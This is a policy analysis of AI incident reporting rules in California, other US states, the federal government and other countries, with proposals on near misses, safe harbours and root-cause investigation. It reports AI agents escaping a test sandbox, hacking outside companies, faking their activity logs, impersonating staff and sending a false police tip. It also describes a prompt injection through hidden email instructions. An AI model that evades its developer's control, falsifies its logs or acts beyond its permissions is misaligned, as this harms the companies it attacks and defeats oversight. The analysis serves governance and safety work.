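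The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

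Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer also has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police rather than OES.

SB 53's 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. If engineers found that a model had almost caused a fatal accident and could do so again the next day, the law would not require them to warn anyone unless the model had also deceived its developer.

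A report has to contain only four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model

If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable, OpenAI could have met these requirements in a few sentences, without naming Hugging Face, identifying the models or explaining the cause. The EU's code of practice calls for much more, including regular updates and a root cause analysis. In California, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

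SB 53's supporters designed it to produce evidence for future policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims, but it notes that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law requires only four items in an incident report, which gives the state little to check.

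OES has set up a secure online portal for reports from companies and the public. It must review reports from companies but may choose whether to review those from the public, so a victim such as Hugging Face could submit a report with no guarantee that anyone would read it. The act does not require OES to investigate. OES and the state attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

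The reports are exempt from California's public records law. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that reporting an incident to the state does not make it public. From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Because there are so few frontier developers, OES may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which developer was involved.

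Large developers must also send OES summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These could alert the state to a problem before it causes harm. The act explicitly permits sharing incident reports and reports from employees with other parts of government, but it doesn't explicitly permit sharing these summaries.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is at most 0.2% of revenue, far below the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no penalty under this part of the law.

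The attorney general can also seek a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its published safety framework. That framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The state might therefore be able to penalise a company for careless testing even if the resulting event was not reportable.

It is unclear whether any company has filed a report. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, whether the portal had received any. According to the transcript published by CalMatters, Snow replied that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but gave no number. He acknowledged that the state had learned of the recent incidents through voluntary public disclosure. OES has since briefed frontier developers on their obligations.

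### The laws in New York and Illinois

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give them 72 hours. All three states define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). From 2027, a company that must report an incident in one state will probably have to report it in all three.

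The shorter deadline would have made little difference in July. OpenAI concluded by 20 July that its models were probably responsible for the breach, and told the public the next day. Counting from 20 July, a 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. The definition of a reportable incident matters more, because events outside it have no deadline. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout by an AI agent had yet clearly met the definition.

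### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

Nobody died or was injured in the breach, and the known damage was far below SB 53's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident, which concerns a model that deceives its developer, could therefore apply, and the breach would have to meet every element of that definition.

Arnold and Llerena treat both GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's internal research model as frontier models. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan mentioned the computing threshold as one of the conditions for a report, but Snow did not say that OpenAI's models fell below it.

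**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to complete their task. In August, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that made deception much easier to argue. According to Mission Local, the investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

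Subverting controls or monitoring counts under the law only if the model uses deception to do it. The agents got past OpenAI's controls by exploiting a software flaw, which is not necessarily deceptive. The faked logs fit the law's description better than the escape does, because a developer relies on logs to see what its agents have done.

This element requires the deception to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". It is probably met, because "this behavior" means the deception, and ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, measures how well models can exploit software. Arnold and Llerena also note that, to their knowledge, OpenAI had not designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. KQED concluded that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but the wording doesn't support such a broad exclusion. A test that invited a model to deceive its supervisors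 would probably be excluded.

Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

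OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control. Both are on that list, but the agents did them on a small scale. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries is much less severe than the mass harm the law describes, and that most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential for harm to some extent.

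The wording poses a further difficulty because the model must use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk, so it may not be enough for the hack as a whole to look dangerous. A lawyer for the state would have to show that the faked logs, or some other deception, made a catastrophe materially more likely. The lawyer could argue that agents that falsify their records can do more damage before anyone stops them. OpenAI could answer that these agents were seeking a test score and caused nothing close to a catastrophe.

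Snow told the August hearing that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, but did not say which element was missing. A spokesperson for OES later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this breach was not reportable.

The state's conclusion is defensible because of the catastrophic risk element. But Snow stated that conclusion 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, when the evidence of deception was weaker. If those findings had changed the answer, the deadline would also have been in question, because the 15 days run from discovery of the incident, and a company may discover an intrusion weeks before it discovers the deception.

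The definition is also hard to apply. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often need more information to tell whether a model was deceptive or an event shows increased risk, and incident reports are supposed to provide it. In practice, the company first decides whether an event meets the definition, using evidence that only it has. To penalise a company for not reporting, the attorney general would then have to persuade a court that the event met every element of the definition.

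### Pressure to change California's law

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants stronger rules there.

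The Governor of California (2025) promised when signing SB 53 that the state's technology department would recommend updates every year, but the act requires the department to review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which kept the July breach outside the law. Snow said OES was evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if they needed to change.

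In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety. At an oversight hearing in October, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a package of bills without waiting for those recommendations (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

### Federal disclosure rules

US federal law requires companies to disclose some incidents because of their effects, whether or not AI caused them. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains the main rules. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Federal laws also require some companies in industries such as healthcare and finance to tell people or regulators about compromised personal data.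 All 50 states have their own data breach laws, with varying requirements.

These rules may not cover a dangerous event that costs the developer little and exposes no personal data. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google's parent company is publicly traded, but it is so large that such an intrusion could easily be immaterial to its investors even if it mattered a great deal to the three companies.

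Other federal powers apply only after the government has learned of an event. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. The Justice Department can prosecute crimes, but the main federal hacking law requires proof that unauthorised access was intentional, which is difficult to establish when an agent acted without instructions. Neither power requires a developer to report what it finds in a test.

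### The White House accord and the federal task force

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. The accord could make incidents less likely or easier to detect, but they present it as a form of self-governance, and it does not fill the gap in federal reporting law.

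After Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on government websites, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and put right any harm without delay. According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how companies should alert federal officials.

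Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. A developer that ignored the task force's demand might lose favour with the government, but it is hard to identify a legal duty it would have broken.

A rule that requires reporting "immediately" also needs to define when the reporting period starts. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. The delay was a couple of weeks at most counted from detection, but more than two months counted from the tip. A deadline that starts at detection is easier to meet, but it doesn't address slow detection.

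Michael's process is meant to cover breaches, hacks and other incidents. The voluntary guide that NIST, NSA and CISA published the day after the meeting concentrates on agents that exceed their operators' limits, and includes channels for sharing incidents and near misses with those agencies. Developers will need to know whether one report can serve both purposes. If it can't, a company in the middle of an emergency could have to describe the same event to several federal offices and three states.

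SB 53 could reduce this duplication. OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then follow it instead of reporting separately to California. But the state could lose access to information if the federal government didn't pass it on.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the events that developers would have to report:

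- ten or more deaths
- $100 million in damage
- sabotage of an instruction to shut down
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control

These thresholds are lower than California's in some respects. A model hiding its actions would qualify, even without proof that it had increased the risk of a catastrophe. The faked logs would therefore put the Hugging Face breach on the list.

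But the bill requires a report only when the event occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses. OpenAI was running a structured test, so the breach would probably be exempt, even though the bill's sponsors cited it as an example of the danger. One could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers, and some European officials make a similar argument about the AI Act's research exemption. California's exclusion is narrower, because it depends on what the test was designed to elicit.

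The mismatch may be due to timing, since the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

Another federal bill, described by Merken and Scarcella, would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The bill would come closer to covering the events of 2026, because many of them began with behaviour that a company could have reported before it caused harm outside the company.

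A different proposal, the Great American AI Act, could weaken the state laws. It is a bipartisan discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced. It would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress passed it, courts might have to decide whether a duty to report incidents counts as regulating model development. SB 53 already has exceptions for cases where federal law overrides it or a federal contract strictly conflicts with it.

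### Other countries

Few governments have a settled system for reporting AI incidents. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The countries are not a representative sample of the world, so the figure is only a rough guide.

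China relies partly on general cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report relatively major cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than those in the American state laws, but the rules cover AI incidents only when they affect networks, systems or data. Separate emergency guidance for generative AI services is voluntary.

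South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The UK has no dedicated AI law, and developers work with its AI Security Institute voluntarily.

India has no general duty to report AI incidents. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend a national incident database. A month earlier, Raju and Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras had published a more detailed plan, *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (2025). It proposes an independent ombudsman to oversee a "federated" database, in which regions and industries keep their own records and a central system can search and combine them.

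Under the plan, developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems would have to report incidents, as would organisations that use AI in their daily work. Citizens could also submit reports, and software would collect cases from news articles and legal documents. Someone harmed by an AI system would complain first to the organisation responsible and could then take the complaint to a national body.

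This plan would cover very different events from those SB 53 covers. If a government algorithm wrongly stopped a family's welfare payments, the family could report it under the plan, whereas California's law would not apply. The Indian definition also includes unauthorised access and unforeseen behaviour by an AI system, so it would cover the Hugging Face breach whether or not the breach involved deception or catastrophic risk. The drawback of such a broad definition is the number of reports. An ombudsman who received every deepfake, wrongful refusal and software failure in a country of more than a billion people would need a large staff or a strict way of setting priorities.

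Incident reports also need to reach other countries, since an American company's agent can break into an Australian government website. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The promise is voluntary and has no deadline, so a signatory could take as long as OpenAI took to warn Services Australia without breaking a time limit.

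## Arguments over near misses, legal protection and the burden of reporting

Most people who have studied the incidents of 2026 want broader reporting rules than those in force, but they disagree about what to add. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identifies seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make. The table applies these choices to two systems that work very differently.

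| Dimension | Options | NASA's aviation system | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Mostly aviation workers and airlines, to NASA | Frontier developers, to the state |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
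| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mainly hazards and near misses | Mainly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Review, and anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |

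Choices about near misses, legal protection and the burden of reporting depend on one another. Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report. A government that wants both may need a separate system for each.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report harm. All three channels would collect the same basic information, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents. Their main evidence is from American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and states collected data in such different ways that no one could combine it.

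### Whether to make near misses compulsory

In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to break into the site, and impersonated the group's staff. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that nobody was harmed and no regulator required a report. Both organisations published accounts anyway, and Trajectory admitted that there had been a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

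Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That pressure works only when a near miss involves another organisation. When OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted file inside the company's own systems in July, no outsider could have revealed it.

GovAI would make such reports compulsory. Its September 2026 brief has seven recommendations for lawmakers:

- extend compulsory reporting to near misses
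- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to trace an agent to its source
- specify what data developers must keep
- test safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports
- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

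Arnold and Llerena also argue that a law requiring reports only after mass deaths or enormous damage gives the government little new information. They would instead require a report when an event changes what the government or the public understands about the risk. Under that test, an unexpected hacking ability or a failed safeguard could be reportable even if it hurt nobody.

Near misses are also much more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

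The same figures support the main objection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues in an issue brief that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses. The Future Society does too, and warns that companies required to report may file poor reports just to comply.

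The number of reports would be manageable if the duty covered only the largest developers. If they had ten harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each one, there would be 3,000 near misses to review. At two hours each, the time the US road safety agency expects to spend on its more complicated crash reports, the work would take 6,000 hours a year, or about three full-time analysts. The workload would be much larger, and perhaps unmanageable, if the duty extended to every business that uses an AI agent.

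Vague reporting triggers are a more serious problem. Wei and Heim describe state laws that excused companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted. Companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A duty to report anything that "could have" caused harm would leave far more room for argument.

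A short list of observable events to report would avoid much of the argument over near misses, because nobody would need to prove what might have happened next. The list could include an agent acting on a system outside its permitted environment, an agent falsifying or disabling its monitoring, and an outsider obtaining a model's weights. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point to a precedent in public health, where governments must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Developers could report lesser events in a periodic summary.

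Incident reports are of little use if nobody reads them. Arnold and Llerena warn that a state agency with limited authority may hold the information without acting on it, so that society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit. The Future Society finds a similar mismatch between government AI safety institutes, which have technical expertise but no enforcement powers, and regulators, which often have enforcement powers but lack the expertise. A legislature that won't pay for analysts should start by requiring reports only for the short list of incidents.

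### How far a safe harbour should go

A safe harbour is a promise that people who report in good faith will not be punished for what they report. Wei and Heim find a consensus that near-miss reporting should at least carry no penalty. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. Firms that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

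IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The White House task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an undated news page from the software vendor Emergent.

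Legal protection could let a company escape responsibility for harm by reporting it. If reporting promptly had protected OpenAI from every claim, Hugging Face would have had to bear the cost of a test it had no part in.

Under a workable safe harbour, regulators could not use a company's incident report as evidence for a fine, but courts could still obtain the underlying logs and other records. Regulators would also waive fines for unintentional events if the company reported them promptly and fully and had not ignored an earlier warning. Victims would keep their right to compensation, and the company would have to tell them what happened.

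Under these terms, OpenAI could have reported its alarm of 5 July with little fear of a fine, and Hugging Face could still have claimed compensation for the later break-in. OpenAI would not have qualified for a waiver over the Medicare breach, because it waited at least 29 days after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government.

Companies would be less candid under this limit than under full immunity, because their lawyers would still worry about claims from victims. It is also uncertain how much companies would respond to a waiver. The doctors in the survey were only predicting their own behaviour, and aviation's waiver mainly protects individuals who could lose their licences. GovAI is therefore right to recommend a pilot programme.

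The Future Society recommends a separate protection from antitrust law, so that competing developers can exchange safety information without being accused of collusion. This protection would take nothing away from victims, provided it covered only safety. It may be less necessary than it sounds, because the Frontier Model Forum says its legal structure already lets members share such information while complying with antitrust law.

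### Public, confidential and anonymous reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who filed it but the public does not, while an anonymous report hides the reporter's identity from both. Anonymity can protect an employee from retaliation, but it prevents investigators from asking them further questions. Wei and Heim found that most compulsory reporting systems for companies use open or confidential reports.

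Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. They also value public scrutiny. After the Hugging Face breach, academics and employees of rival developers quickly raised questions that officials would need to answer. Anonymous summaries would make such scrutiny harder and might still reveal which company was involved.

Different readers should get different versions of an incident report. A regulator needs the company's name and the evidence. Other developers mostly need to know how the failure happened and what fixed it, and a trusted intermediary could tell them that without naming anyone. If the incident harmed anyone outside the company, the public should normally learn the company's name, but only after a delay if the details would help attackers.

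Members of the Frontier Model Forum have privately shared information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities since March 2025. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements but does not name any. It also argues that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. That is reasonable, as long as telling the Forum about an incident does not excuse a company from telling the government.

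### Rules that reward companies for looking less

Arnold and Llerena point out that any duty to report only what a company finds in its own risk assessments creates a perverse incentive. If the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, a company can avoid having anything to report by doing fewer of them or doing them badly.

Suppose one developer tests a model for 1,000 hours and reports five near misses, while its competitor tests a similar model for 50 hours and reports none. The competitor looks safer because it tested less. California's quarterly summaries may have this weakness, since they depend on the developer's own assessments of risk from internal use.

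Minimum standards for testing and monitoring would help. Developers could also regularly report how many near misses they found, how many hours they tested and what share of their agents' activity they monitored. Regulators could then recognise when a low count came from too little testing or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that regular reports also reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

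Matias and Zhang believe that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest.

### Objections from software companies and banks

Trade bodies raised more specific complaints when the European Commission consulted on its draft guidance for high-risk systems. They have a financial interest, since their members would bear the costs, but some of their complaints are sound.

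BSA, which represents business software companies, supports early warnings about real risks. But in *EU: BSA Calls for Smarter, Streamlined AI Incident Oversight* (2025), it argues that reporting every time a model "hiccups" would make the system "noisy, costly" and worse at finding serious incidents. The draft is much narrower than that, since it requires a report only when one of four serious outcomes occurs. BSA has a stronger case when it asks regulators to avoid overlapping reports. Wei and Heim cite at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies in US cybersecurity.

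In *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), AFME argues on behalf of banks and other financial firms that companies should "report once". It says existing rules on finance, product security and data protection already cover every incident it could think of. That claim is too broad, because EU data protection law requires notification of security breaches, and a biased credit scoring system can treat people unlawfully without one.

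AFME also objects that a deployer would have 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident, while the provider would have up to 15 days to tell the authorities. The difference is defensible, because a provider can't correct a fault it doesn't know about. AFME's stronger argument is that a deployer shouldn't have to report an incident that the provider has already reported.

Its most practical suggestion is to put the reference number of any related data protection report on the AI form, so that authorities can match the two. A single place to file reports would also help. In the United States, the Coast Guard's National Response Center receives reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and other emergencies and forwards them to the right agencies, so the person reporting doesn't need to know which one is responsible.

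### Which lessons from aviation apply to AI

The founders of the AI Incident Database hoped to copy aviation's habit of learning from failures, but according to the database, AI differs from aviation in important ways. Even railways had trouble copying aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a similar NASA programme, and that some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers may be even harder to persuade, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to reveal technical details. Labour unions also help run some aviation programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

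Lessons from aviation incidents also last longer than those from AI incidents, because an aircraft type stays in service for decades. AI has no standard equipment, and a developer may replace a model within months. A detailed account of one model's odd behaviour could be out of date before an investigator finishes it. Lessons about the organisation around the model, such as who has the authority to stop a test, should remain useful for longer.

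A single fault in a popular chatbot can affect millions of people in a day. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also correct the fault for all of them at once. Early notice is therefore even more useful than in aviation, and the practice of sending a short warning first and a full analysis later suits AI well.

A developer can record every action an agent takes, which gives AI one clear advantage. Dixon and Frase suggest an equivalent of the flight recorder to save technical data about the model and its surroundings at the time of an incident. It would need to be kept where the agent can't tamper with it, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Sidhu and colleagues add that logging users' data raises privacy concerns, and that the memory systems of current agents may not be good enough for an investigation.

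Independent investigation should also carry over to AI, because a developer has the same interest in a favourable explanation of an incident as an airline does. A waiver based on personal licences would not carry over. The railway programme suggests that few companies would join a purely voluntary system.

### Slow harm across a population

Laws that require a report after a particular event can miss harm that builds up gradually. Gomez and colleagues tested a set of reporting criteria on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for harm made up of many small ones.

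People used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. A rule that assessed each image separately could miss the scale of the harm. EU financial rules deal with this by making firms combine technology incidents that have the same root cause, and AI rules could do the same.

Combining incidents is harder when the harm has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Counting this as an incident would require the company to report it every week indefinitely, but excluding it might mean regulators never hear about it.

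One proposal borrows from finance, where banks track losses from fraud and escalate when those losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, regulators would first agree on common categories of harm, then require continuous monitoring, and then set the level of harm, or the change in it, that triggers a report.

Suppose a particular warning sign normally appears in seven of every 10,000 users, and developers must report any rate that stays above nine for two weeks. If a new version of a chatbot raises the rate to ten for that long, the developer has to report it, even if nobody can identify anyone the chatbot harmed. The total number of people at risk also matters. If the number of users doubled and the rate stayed at seven, a threshold based only on the rate would miss another 500,000 people at risk.

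Developers do not yet measure the same things. OpenAI's figure concerns mental health, while Anthropic has studied conversations that might undermine people's control over their own lives. Anthropic found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Both companies' figures come from occasional studies rather than continuous monitoring. Without common rules, each company would choose its own baseline and could treat an already harmful level as normal.

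A rise above the tolerance would not show that the chatbot was responsible, because people who were already unwell may have started using it more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends surveys and platform data for harms too private or widespread for individual reports. It also says a full analysis should subtract any harm that AI prevents. A rise above the tolerance should therefore lead to an inquiry, with access to the company's data, before anyone decides on a penalty.

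### Open models and agents without a monitor

Most of these proposals assume that a developer can see what its model is doing, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor it. Matias and Zhang describe research at the University of Toronto showing that such models could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to another) that adapts as it spreads. The models' developers would have no logs of such an attack.

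Agents can also be hard to trace. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. GovAI's recommendation on tracing agents would help most in cases like this, but it is harder to enforce when people can modify the agent's software.

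Matias and Zhang argue that laws based on the computing power used in training overlook these risks, and they would also consider how independently an agent acts, what tools it has and where people use it. Under that approach, a small model that controls a hospital's appointments could matter more than a much larger one that only drafts emails.

They would extend reporting to the whole supply chain. Both the company that offers an agent to customers and the business that uses it could report what they see. Members of the public will often go to these companies first. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Requiring companies to pass on serious complaints would therefore bring in many incidents that a public reporting form would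 miss.

Small operators would need a simple form and a high reporting threshold, or the burden could discourage harmless uses of open models. Criminals will not report their own attacks, so the first report will usually have to come from a victim.

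## Investigating the cause of an incident

The first person to report an AI incident often knows what happened but not why. The same harm can have several possible causes, and each needs a different fix. If an agent leaks private files after reading a malicious email, its developer might need to filter emails better, retrain the model or remove the agent's access to the files.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out a method for finding the causes of incidents involving AI agents. It adapts the method from human factors research, which traces accidents in fields such as aviation back through a chain of causes, from one person's mistake to an organisation's practices.

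### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, its training methods, the standing instructions that the developer gives it, and the "scaffolding", which is the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job. The task may be unclear, a tool may be faulty or have too much access, or the information may be missing, false or malicious.
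- **Cognitive errors** are mistakes in how the agent handles the job. It may overlook information, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one incorrectly.

The word "cognitive" only describes mistakes that an observer can see in the agent's behaviour, and doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person. These errors come last in the chain of causes, after the system and contextual factors that lead to them, so "the agent misunderstood" is rarely a complete explanation.

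Even developers can struggle to identify system factors. When a 2025 update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

Outsiders have much less information. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. The public record doesn't show whether the model mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. A filter might help in both cases, but the second would also suggest a problem with the model's training.

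The method has no separate category for decisions by managers, although the aviation scheme that inspired it has two, one for supervision and one for the organisation. This is a serious gap, because a full account of the Hugging Face breach has to include OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, which was not a property of the agent, its task or its reasoning.

### One unauthorised purchase

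Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to "sort out a new printer". The agent compares prices, then buys a $900 printer with the company's card. The manager wanted only a list of options. The table shows some possible causes and the records that would help an investigator test them.

| Kind of cause | Possible explanation | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | The software that asks for approval did not recognise the shop's checkout page as a payment | Logs from the scaffolding, and a record of recent changes to it |
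| Contextual: task | "Sort out" could mean "buy" | The manager's exact request |
| Contextual: information | A web page contained a hidden instruction to order at once | A copy of the page as the agent received it |
| Contextual: tools | The agent could use the company card for a job that only required searching | The agent's permissions and the card's settings |
| Cognitive | The agent took a request for advice as an order to buy | The agent's written reasoning and its actions |

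The last row could be more specific. If the manager had added "don't order yet" and the agent missed it, the agent made an observation error. If the agent read the instruction but bought the printer because a discount was about to end, it made a decision-making error. If it meant to save the printer in a basket but pressed the wrong button, it made an execution error.

According to Ezell and colleagues, records of the model's reasoning, its actions and the times of those actions help with all three groups. Documentation about a tool mostly helps with contextual factors, and the developer's change log mostly helps with system factors.

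### A fault tree for the purchase

A list of possible causes doesn't show how they combine. Safety engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the unwanted event and works backwards. At each branch, either all the conditions below it must hold (an "AND" gate) or any one of them is enough (an "OR" gate). Here is a small tree for the printer:

- The agent buys the printer without approval. **AND:**
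  - The agent tries to buy it. **OR:**
    - It misinterprets an unclear request.
    - It follows a hidden instruction on a web page.
    - It presses the wrong button.
  - The agent is able to use the company card.
  - The approval step fails. **OR:**
    - Nobody turned it on.
    - The software did not recognise the payment.

The agent could have attempted the purchase in three ways, and the approval step could have failed in two, so six combinations could have caused the event. All six require access to the card, so removing that access would have prevented the purchase.

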